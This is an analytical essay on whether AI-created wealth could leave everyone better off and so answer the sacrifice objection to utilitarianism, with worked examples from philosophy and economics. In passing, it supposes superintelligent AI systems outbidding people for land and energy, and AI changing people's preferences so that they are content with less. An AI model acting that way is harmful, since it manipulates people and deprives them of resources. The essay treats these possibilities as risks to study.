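# Does AI Wealth That Benefits Everyone Answer the Sacrifice Objection to Utilitarianism?

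## What is the sacrifice objection, and how could abundance make it moot?

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act, policy or institution depends on how much well-being it produces. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick compare options by adding up everyone's gains, subtracting everyone's losses, and preferring the option with the higher total. A maximizer is any person, institution or AI system that always picks the available option with the greatest total well-being.

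Many people reject utilitarianism on the grounds that it permits or requires making some people worse off whenever others gain more in total. This is the sacrifice objection. Suppose a policy takes 10 units of well-being from one person and gives 3 units to each of five others. Total well-being rises by 5, so a maximizer with no better option adopts the policy. With enough winners, the individual gains can be tiny. If 1,001 people gain 1 unit each, their gains outweigh one person's loss of 1,000.

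Some writers expect advanced AI to create so much wealth that everyone could gain. If they are right, a maximizer might never need to make anyone worse off, and the choice the objection describes would no longer come up. This argument from abundance is complicated, partly because "worse off" depends on what we compare with, and partly because people who object to sacrifice object to different things.

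### Separate lives

The best-known diagnosis of what is wrong with such a trade comes from the American philosopher John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). A person may accept a loss now for the sake of a larger gain later. Rawls argues that the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism is to extend this rule to a whole society, so that losses to some people are balanced against gains to others. To do this, the utilitarian imagines an impartial and sympathetic spectator who takes each person's place in turn, feels their pleasures and pains as his own, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. Because this merges many people into one, Rawls concludes that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

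This verdict rests on what philosophers call the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss, because each has only their own life. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Rawls quotes in a footnote, could not see the difficulty. If it is rational to choose the pain of a dentist's visit to prevent a toothache, he asked, why is it not rational to choose a similar pain for Jones if that is the only way to spare Robinson a pain as bad as the toothache? Critics answer that Jones, unlike the dental patient, gets no relief in return for his pain.

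Rawls grants that under most conditions, at least in a reasonably advanced civilization, violating the liberty of a few does not produce the greatest sum of advantages. He objects that this "simply happens" to be so, and that a utilitarian has no reason in principle to refuse when a violation would produce the greatest sum. Utilitarians have long replied that such sacrifices rarely increase the total. The argument from abundance strengthens this reply by claiming that, with AI wealth, they never would.

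In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) draws the same contrast between one life and many. People diet, save and visit the dentist for their own later benefit, but society is not a larger person who accepts a loss now and enjoys the benefit later. There are only individuals, and a person who loses out for the sake of others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Nozick concludes that morality contains side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to achieve a goal, however good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that the rights behind these constraints come before any social contract and bind governments as well as individuals.

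A side constraint is stricter than a goal of reducing rights violations. An official might be able to calm a murderous mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If the official aimed to keep rights violations low, he would punish the man, since the mob would violate many more rights. A side constraint would still forbid the punishment.

Nozick's passage contains two complaints, that a person suffers an uncompensated loss and that others use her, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a weaver loses 10 because a new factory sells cheaper cloth to five customers, who gain 3 each. Her loss is uncompensated, but nobody has used her, because the customers would have gained just as much if she had never existed. In a case Nozick discusses, a man accepts a deal on terms that satisfy him, though he would have refused had he known what the other side meant to do with his contribution.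 According to Nozick, the other side is using him as a means, even though he received enough to agree.

Wealth can settle the weaver's complaint, because she no longer has a loss if she gets 10 or more from the factory's proceeds. It is much harder to see how extra wealth helps the deceived man, whose complaint was never about what he lost. Nozick allows that people are not mere means if they gain enough from an exchange to take part willingly, even if they dislike some of the ways others use their contribution. So shared gains matter to him when they lead people to agree, and a maximizer that hands out benefits without asking anyone has not met that condition.

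Rawls distinguishes treating people as ends from treating them as means differently. On his account, we treat people as ends when we forgo any gain that does not improve everyone's expectations, and as means when we lower the prospects of those who already have less so that others can have more. This makes the complaint that people are used nearly the same as the complaint that they lose out. Wealth that raised everyone's prospects would therefore largely answer both, provided everyone also kept the equal basic liberties that Rawls puts first.

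Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, divide the objection differently, into a demand for compensation, a worry that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers of well-being, and an intuition that many small benefits should not add up to outweigh one person's severe harm. They reply that requiring compensation would give everyone a veto over any policy that makes them worse off, including taxes to help people in need. Proponents of the argument from abundance instead accept the demand for compensation and try to satisfy it. Their argument is a weaker answer to the other two concerns, since a maximizer could enrich everyone while still regarding them as interchangeable.

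### Better off than what?

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. The trade in which one person loses 10 and five people gain 3 each is not a Pareto improvement, because the first person ends up worse off. Every Pareto improvement raises total well-being, since there are gains and no losses. But many changes raise the total while leaving someone worse off, and these trouble critics of utilitarianism.

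A weaker standard, the Kaldor–Hicks test, requires only a potential Pareto improvement, which is a change whose winners could compensate its losers and still gain, whether or not they do so. If the units in the example are money, each of the five winners could give the loser 2, which would restore the loser's 10 and leave each winner 1 ahead. The trade therefore passes the test even if nobody hands over anything. So a forecast that the winners from AI *could* fully compensate the losers doesn't answer the sacrifice objection, because it describes the situation the objection is about.

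AI researchers have begun to treat the total and the gain to everyone as separate targets. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers a population made up of several types of people who all use the same algorithm. Its measure of utilitarian social welfare takes the expected utility that each type gets with the algorithm, weights it by how common that type is, and sums the results. Its measure of "uplift" requires that every type expect more utility with the algorithm than from doing the task alone:

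E[uᵢ(with the algorithm)] > E[uᵢ(alone)], for every type i

Suppose two equally common types of people would each get 5 alone, but with the algorithm one gets 9 and the other 4. Average welfare rises from 5 to 6.5, but there is no uplift because the second type loses. Uplift is slightly stricter than a Pareto improvement, since each type has to gain rather than just be no worse off. It also specifies the baseline for those gains, which most talk of shared gains leaves open. Each type has to do better than it would on the same task without help.

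Whether someone counts as better or worse off can depend entirely on the baseline, which is the situation used for comparison. Suppose a woman's well-being is 10 today, would be 12 in a future without AI, and will be 11 in the future with it. She gains 1 compared with today but loses 1 compared with the future without AI. The reverse can also happen. If a man with a worsening illness is at 10 today, would fall to 6 without AI, and will be at 9 with it, he ends up worse off than today but better off than he would have been without AI.

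Writers on AI use both baselines. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, on how AI could reconcile rival powers, the technologist Eric Drexler described futures that more or less everyone would prefer. His later essay of the same title compares those futures with "the current state". The venture-capital firm Khosla Ventures published a prediction that everyone will be better off with AI "than in a world without it", if society handles the change correctly. The woman with 11 is better off by the essay's standard, but she would be a counterexample to the firm's prediction.

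The gap between the two baselines grows over time. World output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, according to *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), a paper on how governments should approach machines far more capable than people. If that pace continued without AI, the average person's income 35 years from now would be about twice today's. Someone who started at the average and whose income rose by only half over those years would be richer than they are today but poorer than they would have been without AI.

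Another weakness of a baseline fixed at today's level is that the richer people become, the more a maximizer can take from them without leaving them below it. Suppose AI lifts someone from 10 to 40, and a maximizer later takes 25 of that because others would gain more from it. She still has 15, which is more than the 10 she started with, so by this baseline she has not been sacrificed, though she and Nozick would disagree.

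At the other extreme, "worse off" could mean worse off than under some other available option. Almost every choice would then leave someone worse off, because any division of wealth gives most people less than the division that favors them most. Egalitarians would fail this test just as utilitarians would.

Of the two baselines in use, the world without AI probably fits the sacrifice objection better than the world today. The objection concerns what a choice did to someone, and the choice gets no credit for growth that would have happened anyway. But no one can observe the world without AI, so the comparison will always rest on an estimate. A defender of the argument has to use the same baseline throughout, because showing that everyone is better off than today doesn't answer someone who complains that AI left him worse off than he would have been without it.

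### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument from abundance runs as follows.

1. The sacrifice objection applies only when the maximizer's best option leaves someone worse off.
2. Advanced AI makes outcomes possible in which everyone gains.
3. The maximizer would choose one of those outcomes.
4. So the sacrifice objection never applies.

The full argument is a reconstruction. Writers on AI abundance assert step 2, mostly for purposes that have little to do with defending utilitarianism, and the other steps have to come from other sources.

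Rawls lends some support to step 1. He notes that David Hume, unlike Bentham, seems to mean by "utility" something close to the common good. On that reading, institutions meet the standard when they serve everyone's interests, at least in the long run. Rawls says that utility in this sense does not, at first glance, conflict with the priority of justice, because nobody's gain has to outweigh anybody else's disadvantage. The argument from abundance amounts to a prediction that AI will make Bentham's standard and Hume's agree.

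On one reading of Rawls, this would not be enough. In *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, a Japanese study, Ikeda (2010) argues that Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism is about justification, not about policies that sacrifice equality or fairness to the total. According to Ikeda, people have a claim to reasons they can accept from their own point of view, and utilitarianism tells each of them only that their welfare was counted in the total. If Ikeda is right, step 1 is false of the most famous version of the objection. We can test step 1 by asking whether the objection would still stand if no one were ever sacrificed.

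Step 2 has the most advocates. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei hopes for a "positive-sum outcome where everyone is better off" that people can rally around. Bostrom and colleagues, advising policymakers of any moral persuasion, argue that after enough growth a small fraction of output could nearly maximize many of the things people value. The forum essay *Solving the trolley problem and other moral dilemmas* is closer in spirit to the whole argument, though it is about moral dilemmas in general. It recommends using technological abundance and better institutions to remove moral trade-offs, for example with clean energy that costs less than fossil fuel, instead of arguing over how to divide fixed resources.

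Drexler's model of two parties who each hold half of a stock of resources shows the arithmetic of step 2 most clearly. If the stock grows by 50 percent and one party takes nine-tenths of it, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15. If the stock grows a thousandfold and one party again takes nine-tenths, the other ends with 100, two hundred times what it had. Growth on that scale leaves a great deal of room for everyone to gain. But the later essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* says only that "(almost)" everyone would be better off, and it explicitly sets aside the disruption the change would bring. That is enough for Drexler's purpose, which is to give rival powers less to fight over, but not for a defense of utilitarianism, because the sacrifice objection is about the people who don't end up better off.

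Step 2 therefore depends mainly on whether AI-scale wealth could leave everyone better off, and the answer depends partly on which losses we count. Some people may lose income during the transition. Others may die from risks that everyone had reason to accept beforehand, or may keep their income but lose rank or power.

Step 3 has the least support in this literature and is easily mistaken for part of step 2. An outcome in which everyone gains could be possible without having the highest total. Drexler argues that rivals have reason to settle on such an outcome, because a party that tries to seize nearly everything adds little to its own well-being and risks a ruinous conflict. But that reason depends on each side's fear of the others, and a maximizer in full control would have nobody to fear. Rawls wrote that if institutions allow only those inequalities that benefit everyone, they might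 also produce the most good, "but it would be a coincidence". A defender of step 3 has to explain why abundance would reliably lead a maximizer to choose an outcome in which everyone gains.

Even if the first three steps hold for the large decision about how to share AI wealth, the word "never" in step 4 also covers every later decision. Chappell and Meissner describe two poison victims and enough anti-venom to save one. A richer world would stock more anti-venom, which is a fair reply to this case but not to cases where two people want something that only one of them can have. Step 4 therefore also depends on which conflicts remain when material goods are plentiful.

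## Could AI-scale wealth leave everyone better off?

Step 2 of the argument from abundance claims only that advanced AI makes it possible for everyone to gain. The more an economy grows, the smaller the share of it a person needs to stay as well off as before. If output doubles, she can lose half of her share without getting poorer, and if it grows a thousandfold, she can lose 99.9 percent.

### How much growth is enough?

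In Drexler's model of two parties with half a unit each, a party's well-being is the logarithm of its resources. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth exactly as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The logarithm stands in for diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of each further unit of wealth to add less well-being than the one before. With ln for the natural logarithm, a party's gain or loss is:

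change in well-being = ln(resources afterwards ÷ 0.5)

The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* shows the results as diagrams. Working them out from the formula gives these figures:

| Party's share of the total afterwards | After 1.5-fold growth | After 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.20 | +5.30 |
| 50% | +0.41 | +6.91 |
| 90% | +0.99 | +7.50 |

After thousandfold growth, a party that receives a tenth of the total gains 5.30, roughly three-quarters of what it would gain from an equal split. The share a party needs to break even falls from one-third to one two-thousandth.

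Drexler gives 3.5 percent a year as the usual rate of world growth. At that rate, output takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Nobody today bargains over how to divide the world's output two centuries from now, but Drexler argues that AI could bring growth on that scale within the period that today's decision-makers plan for.

The formula supports the claim that both parties can gain better than it supports Drexler's further claim that abundance weakens the motive for greed. Raising a party's share from half to nine-tenths adds 0.59 whether wealth has grown a thousandfold or not at all. The essay acknowledges this problem in a footnote and gives a psychological answer, that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. That is probably true, but then the logarithm understates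 how quickly people come to have enough.

Drexler also names losses that the model leaves out. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he imagines a future without poverty in which the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft". He thinks it would be harder to reduce oppression while keeping everyone's relative position, because people with great wealth and security tend to use them at others' expense. The essay adds that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". In the model, each of the two parties cares only about its own holdings. If one wanted to control the other, no amount of growth would satisfy both.

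The model also leaves out disruption. Drexler sets it aside because he considers it "in practice a moot point" whether any realistic future, taken as a whole, is preferable to the present. The parties in the model are blocs, and a bloc with a tenth of an economy that has grown a thousandfold is rich even if some of its members have nothing.

Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of its output would give every human being $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For 7.6 billion people, the income alone would cost $304 trillion a year, which is 5 percent of about $6 quadrillion. World output would therefore have to be 75 times its 2017 level at market exchange rates, or about 50 times after adjusting for local prices. Dividing world output equally in 2017 would have given each person $11,000, or $17,000 with the adjustment, so redistribution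 alone could not have provided $40,000 each.

Growth of that size takes about six doublings of output per person, or around 210 years at the pace of the past century. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that output could double every year, or even every month, once computers can run emulations of human brains.

They conclude that avoiding a complete lack of generosity would matter most in such a world. In a poor state, it hardly matters whether the government gives foreigners 0.1 percent of output or nothing. In an extremely rich state, 0.1 percent might give everyone on earth an excellent life, and raising the figure to 10 percent would add much less. They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

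But a guaranteed $40,000 would not leave everyone better off. A dentist who earned $150,000 before AI took over her work would lose $110,000 a year, though she would also have healthcare that no one can buy today. Making up everyone's losses would cost less than that guarantee. Replacing all of the world's 2017 output would take between 1.3 and 2.1 percent of a $6 quadrillion economy. If output would have doubled without AI, matching that would still take less than 5 percent. So the case for step 2 is, if anything, stronger than the $40,000 example suggests.

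But this cheaper scheme requires someone to know what each person lost. An equal payment to everyone avoids this problem, but it has to be large enough to compensate the people who lost most. Paying everyone $150,000, so that the dentist breaks even, would take about 19 percent of the same economy.

The size of the gains would depend on where they come from. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can do research to fit a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Their *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that this progress would more than double average incomes, since technology has added about 1 percent a year over the last century, and 1 percent compounded for a hundred years multiplies income by 2.7. In Drexler's model, a party that started with half would then still need about 19 percent of the larger total to break even,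 so many ways of dividing that total would leave it worse off.

They expect a much larger increase from AI and robot labor, perhaps with thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person who wants them. The room for everyone to gain comes mostly from this labor. An economy with better inventions but few robots would be richer than ours, but not rich enough to compensate its losers easily.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the best outcome "radical shared abundance" and warn that it isn't guaranteed. The gains could go to only a few people. Governments could also restrict growth, especially where entrenched interests oppose it or where most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet. They argue for agreeing to share the gains before anyone knows who will lead in AI, because at that point the United States and China should both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the resources to a 20 percent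 chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

### When does "could gain" become "does gain"?

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz complain that their profession sets itself "too easy a goal" when it shows only that technology can make everyone better off. In their 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, they ask what an economy would need for people who lose their wages to AI to end up better off.

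One model starts with an economy in which people can insure against every risk, including the risk that an invention makes their skills worthless. People buy this insurance before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. When AI arrives, the contracts oblige the winners to pay the losers, and everyone gains.

Nobody sells such insurance. Workers' ancestors would have had to buy it before anyone took AI seriously, because the premium rises as soon as the threat becomes real, and having to pay a high premium is already a loss. It is also hard to write a contract about something no one has invented. The natural insurers would be the innovators, but they know more about AI than the workers do and would have little reason to innovate if they had signed away all their returns.

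Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a government that compensates displaced workers is providing what a perfect market would have provided. This is a good reply to the objection that redistribution interferes with the market, but it doesn't ensure that workers are compensated. Without compensation, a driver who would have bought insurance against losing his job, but had no chance to, still loses his income.

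In their next case, there is no insurance, but governments can redistribute money at no cost. Suppose workers and owners each have 50, and AI leaves the workers with 40 and the owners with 65. The total has risen by 5. If the owners hand over more than 10 and less than 15, both groups end up ahead. If they hand over nothing, AI has still produced a potential Pareto improvement, but the workers are 10 worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz consider it rational for workers in that position to resist, and they describe the Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in England around 1800, as responding rationally to uncompensated losses.

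Real transfers have costs, because taxes can discourage people from working and investing. Suppose the owners lose 2 units for every unit the workers receive. The workers still need 10 to break even, so the owners must give up 20. That leaves the owners with 45, less than they had before AI, so no transfer makes both groups better off. Korinek and Stiglitz say some economists think the world is like this, and they question whether such a change should be called "innovation".

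Abundance helps most here. If AI raises the owners from 50 to 500 instead of 65, the same transfer leaves them with 480. Even if nine-tenths of every payment were wasted, giving the workers 10 would cost the owners 100 and leave them with 400. After growth on the scale Drexler imagines, waste alone would rarely keep transfers from leaving everyone better off. But the owners might still refuse to pay. Korinek and Stiglitz note that workers have little reason to believe innovators who promise support once they are rich enough but keep saying they aren't rich enough yet. Whether anyone could enforce the promise depends on who has power by then.

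An invention can also raise what an economy can physically produce while reducing what people can actually get from it. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Better methods increased harvests, and crop prices and farm incomes collapsed. Many farmers could not afford to move to the cities, because their land had lost its value and no one would lend to them. City workers then suffered too, since farmers could no longer afford manufactured goods. On one interpretation, which Stiglitz developed with other colleagues, this helped cause the Great Depression.

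In a case like that, even costless transfers fail, because there isn't enough left to restore both groups. Korinek and Stiglitz do not claim that AI will follow this path. The downturn in their Depression example ended when government spending during the Second World War moved people to the cities and retrained them. The example shows a risk during the transition, but it provides little evidence about how wealthy an economy eventually becomes.

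Companies may also develop technologies that make it harder to leave everyone better off, because they choose inventions for private profit, which can differ from the benefit to society. Korinek and Stiglitz mention high-frequency trading as a possible example but doubt that most AI is like it. They suggest that governments could still steer innovation toward technology that replaces less labor.

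Korinek and Stiglitz cannot say for certain which of these economies we live in, partly because the answer depends on laws that a society can change. A government that can adjust patents, antitrust rules and public education as well as taxes has more ways to raise workers' incomes. They think this makes a Pareto improvement, which leaves no one worse off, more likely, but they do not rule out that it could be impossible.

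They also concede that if we count every person, clear Pareto improvements "will be very difficult to find". An entrepreneur loses when a competitor brings out a better product, even if entrepreneurs as a class do well. The paper therefore analyzes broad groups such as workers and innovators, which makes sense for economists who want to know whether a technology will have political support. But the sacrifice objection is about individuals, and a gain for the average worker does not compensate a driver who has lost his livelihood.

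Korinek and Stiglitz propose safety nets for such individuals, and a defender of step 2 should probably appeal to this proposal. AI-scale wealth would allow a safety net far more generous than any that exists today.

### Where would the compensation come from?

A government that wants to compensate workers has to tax something, and Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model to show what. Output Y depends on capital K and on labor, which is the sum of human labor H and machine labor M:

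Y = F(K, H + M)

The model adds human and machine labor together, so a unit of machine labor can perfectly replace a unit of human labor. This assumption is pessimistic for workers. Two other assumptions are constant returns to scale, so that doubling both capital and labor doubles output, and competition, so that each unit of labor earns what the last unit adds to output.

Suppose output is the square root of capital times labor, and the economy has 100 units of each, with all the labor done by humans. Output is 100, and workers and capital owners get 50 each. Now add 21 units of machine labor. Output rises to 110, but the wage falls by about 9 percent because labor is less scarce. The human workers get 45.5, the machine owners get 9.5 and the capital owners get 55.

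The workers have lost 4.5, while the capital owners have gained 5 without doing anything. If the government moves 4.5 from the capital owners to the workers, the workers are back where they began, the capital owners are still 0.5 ahead, and the machine owners keep everything they earned.

The example is no accident. Writing F_LL for the change in the wage when labor grows by one unit, and F_KL for the change in the return on each unit of capital, the model implies:

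(H + M) × F_LL + K × F_KL = 0

When one more unit of machine labor arrives, existing labor loses exactly what capital gains. Human workers bear only part of that loss, because the machines already at work also earn less. Capital's gain is therefore always large enough to cover the workers' loss.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a tax on such a windfall does no economic harm. The owners built their capital before they knew AI would make it more valuable, so a tax on the unexpected part of their return cannot have discouraged them from building it. They concede that in practice a government would have to tell old capital from new, because a tax on new capital would discourage investment.

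In the long run, the number of factories grows along with the number of machines. If nothing else is scarce, capital can grow in proportion to total labor, and the human wage can stay where it was. Workers' share of income then shrinks toward zero, but their incomes do not fall.

The more worrying possibility is that growth is limited by something nobody can make more of, such as land. As machines multiply, competition for land could drive up its price, so that real wages fall and landowners collect all the gains. Housing costs alone could leave workers worse off, even if their pay stays the same, by forcing them to live farther from their jobs.

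But this bad outcome for workers is also the easiest to fix with taxes. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas taxing factories may lead to fewer factories. A government can therefore take much of the landowners' windfall and give it to workers without shrinking the economy. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that labor-replacing technology can be a Pareto improvement as long as governments can tax such gains. They set aside the politics of doing so.

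They also consider a government that has no harmless tax. Longer patents would encourage innovators to build more worker-replacing machines, and a tax on capital could then compensate workers for what they lost. This works if the tax doesn't lead owners to supply much less capital. Giving workers shares in companies could also help, since their incomes would then rise with profits.

Scarce land becomes a greater danger if AI systems can own property themselves. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a future in which superintelligent AI systems act for themselves and compete with people for land and energy. These systems could multiply quickly and outbid people until many could no longer afford to raise children. A fixed payment of $40,000 would then buy less every year. Two possible remedies depend on AI systems respecting property rights. One would forbid people to sell their land and energy rights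 to AI systems, and the other would pay people an income that rises with resource prices.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar concern about digital minds, which people or the minds themselves could copy at very little cost. If such minds have interests that count morally, "everyone" could soon mean far more than 7.6 billion, and even an enormous economy might support each of them only at subsistence level. Without some limit on creating new minds, no level of output can guarantee that everyone has plenty. Bostrom and colleagues recommend coordinated limits.

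### What would people earn if machines could do every job?

People need compensation only if they lose income in the first place, and recent models disagree about whether they would. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his model means that computing power can perform all economically valuable work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Restrepo writes the amount of work done on a task as:

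X = L + Q ÷ α

Here L is human labor, Q is computing power, and α is the computing power needed to match one unit of human labor on that task. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. A worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power that could replace her. If doing an hour of a nurse's work takes computing power that could earn $60 elsewhere, her hour is worth $60.

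Labor's share of income goes to zero in Restrepo's model, but workers can still be richer than they are now, because a tiny share of a gigantic economy can be worth more than a large share of today's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that Restrepo shows total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. If so, workers as a group would need no compensation to stay level with today.

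However, total wages can hold steady or rise while some workers lose income. If one worker's wage rises from 50 to 90 while another's falls from 50 to 20, total wages rise by 10, but the second worker is poorer. Wages that only match their level before AGI may also fall short of what workers would have earned without AI, because pay would probably have kept growing.

Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may never be automated, because most of what people do for a living isn't important enough for anyone to spend scarce computing power on replacing it (Fortune, 2026).

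*Some Simple Economics of AGI* disputes his account of what holds growth back. In its model, the scarce resource is people's capacity to check what AI agents produce. If companies run more and more agents without enough human oversight, the economy fills up with work that looks valuable but isn't, which drains real capital. Measured output could then rise much faster than the wealth available to compensate anyone.

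Another disagreement is about physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if machines can never take over some essential physical task. The title refers to an old observation in robotics, that computers handle abstract reasoning more easily than movements that come naturally to people. In the paper's main result, cognitive and physical work each account for a fixed share of the value of output, and labor's share settles at β, the weight of physical work in the formula. If β is 0.2, workers as a group keep 20 percent of output no matter how large the economy becomes. That is far better for them than a share that goes to zero, but it depends on one kind of task never being automated.

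Whether workers gain from AI depends a good deal on how easily it can replace them. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation always raises output per worker, but it can raise or lower wages. If AI and labor work well enough together, as they do in the model's baseline, wages rise, though more slowly than output. If AI can replace labor perfectly, wages fall.

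Past evidence is fairly encouraging. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share of income going to labor accounted for 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Automation raised output enough that workers earned more from a smaller share. In their model, wages peak at a certain labor share, and they estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are all still above it, so more automation should raise wages in all twelve. But these economies still need many workers. The labor share at which wages peak depends on how much capital there is per worker, so we can't use today's estimates to predict what would happen if machines could do nearly everything.

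If wages become a small part of income, most of the gains will go to people who own capital. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed labor. Extra hammers are worth little without workers to use them, and they make workers more valuable, so investment by the rich also raised wages. With full automation, capital no longer needs labor. In Patel's summary of the essay, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up controlling whole galaxies.

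The poorest could gain even while the richest gain far more, so extreme inequality doesn't refute step 2, but it does make everyone else's gains depend on a small group of owners. Trammell and Patel argue that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to their essay, separates this claim from the forecast that labor's share will go to zero. It criticizes the debate for conflating several questions, including how quickly equipment wears out and who actually pays a given tax. Who pays matters a lot for compensation, because if owners can pass a tax on to their customers, some of the people it is meant to compensate end up paying it.

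The owners may also live in a different country from the people who lose. In an interview with the research organization Forethought, Trammell discusses why automation could end catch-up growth, in which poor countries grow faster than rich ones. Suppose incomes in a poor country are 10 today and would rise to 40 without AI but only to 25 with it. AI would leave its people better off than they are today but worse off than they would have been without it. Their government can't make up the difference by redistributing income at home, so someone abroad would have to pay. Korinek and Stiglitz likewise argue that a country that loses from a change in world prices needs transfers from other countries to recover.

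### Can money make up for every loss?

Korinek and Stiglitz point out that jobs can give people meaning and dignity as well as income. A worker who loses such a job is still worse off even if a grant replaces her full salary. For workers like her, they would subsidize jobs instead of handing out cash. They add that most people find meaning after they retire, so this loss may not be permanent.

Drexler's talk describes a future in which production is limited only by the laws of physics and could supply almost any quantity of goods. But more goods help a person only if they can replace what she lost.

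Economists usually assume that wealth can be redistributed to leave everyone better off. The second welfare theorem holds that, under certain conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) argues that several of those conditions may fail once AI systems are more capable than the institutions that govern them.

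One of these conditions is that people's preferences stay the same. If an AI system can change what people want, it could leave them with less and make them content with it. Everyone would then report being better off, but their reports would be no evidence that anyone had gained.

Perrier also describes rights over one's own life that are "non-fungible", meaning that no quantity of goods would leave a person exactly as well off without the right as with it. The definition doesn't settle which rights these are. A patient's right to refuse treatment may be one, since many people would not sell it at any price. If someone loses such a right, neither 1.5-fold nor thousandfold growth can compensate her for it.

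## Would a maximizer choose an outcome in which everyone gains?

Even if wealth could make up for every loss, step 3 of the argument would still need its own defense, because a maximizer's total doesn't depend on what each person had before. Suppose two people are at 10 each. One policy would bring both to 15, for a total of 30. Another would leave one at 8 and bring the other to 40, for a total of 48. The maximizer picks the second, even though the first would have made both people better off.

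How often this would happen in a very rich world depends on how many people there are and how they turn wealth into well-being. The four cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. The first three are simple models with invented numbers, and the last comes from a paper about digital minds. The models assume that transferring wealth wastes none of it and discourages nobody from working. That is false today, which gives a utilitarian good reason to let productive people keep much of what they earn. It would be closer to the truth if machines did the work.

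### Illustration 1: everyone benefits from wealth in the same way

Suppose each person's well-being is the natural logarithm of their wealth, as in Drexler's two-party model. One more unit of wealth then adds about 1/w to the well-being of someone who has w. If one person has 20 units and another has 5, moving a small amount from the richer to the poorer lowers the richer person's well-being by about 1/20 per unit and raises the poorer person's by about 1/5. Total well-being keeps rising until the two have the same amount, so the maximizer divides wealth equally. The same result holds for any number of people, with or without the logarithm, as long as wealth affects everyone's well-being in the same way and each further unit adds less than the last.

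Now take ten people, nine with 1 unit each and one with 91. They have 100 units in total, or 10 on average. If total wealth grows G-fold and the maximizer divides it equally, each person ends up with 10 × G, so the rich man gains only if G is more than 9.1. In general, a person gains only if:

growth in total wealth > the person's holding ÷ the average holding

Each party in Drexler's model starts with half, so this ratio is 1, and any growth would leave both better off under a maximizer.

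With fivefold growth, the maximizer gives each of the ten people 50. Nine of them are then fifty times as rich as before, and the rich man has lost 41. Giving him 92 and the others 45.3 each would have left everyone better off than before, but the total gain in well-being would have been 34.3 instead of 34.6. Although the difference is small, a maximizer chooses the equal split because its total is higher.

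The rich man needs even more growth if the baseline is the world without AI, because his fortune would have grown there too. If everyone's wealth would have doubled anyway, total wealth has to grow 18.2-fold before he gains.

Real fortunes are much further from the average. Forbes estimated Elon Musk's wealth at $890 billion on December 1, 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). The world average can be estimated from the wealth of millionaires. AdvisorAnalyst's *The Global Wealth Report 2025 by UBS* counts 60 million adults with more than $1 million, who make up 1.6 percent of the world's adults and own 48.1 percent of its wealth. InvestmentNews' *US adults are the second wealthiest in the world on average* gives figures that put this group's combined wealth at $226 trillion. Together, these numbers imply an average of about $125,000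 per adult at the end of 2024. According to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), global wealth grew by 10.8 percent in 2025, which would bring the average to roughly $139,000.

Musk's fortune is about 6.4 million times an adult's equal share of the world's current wealth. For him to gain from an equal division, the world would have to become more than six million times as rich, which would take around 455 years at Drexler's usual growth rate of 3.5 percent. After thousandfold growth, an equal division would give every adult $139 million, but Musk would lose more than 99.9 percent of his fortune. His wealth is hard to measure because most of it is shares whose price depends on future growth. In The Straits Times' *Elon Musk worth $1 trillion in new Forbes list* (2026), the business scholar David Kirsch suggests that the actual assets might be worth a third of the estimate, which would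 reduce the ratio to about two million.

Even someone with $1 million gains only if world wealth grows more than sevenfold, and an adult with the North American average of $660,000 needs almost fivefold growth.

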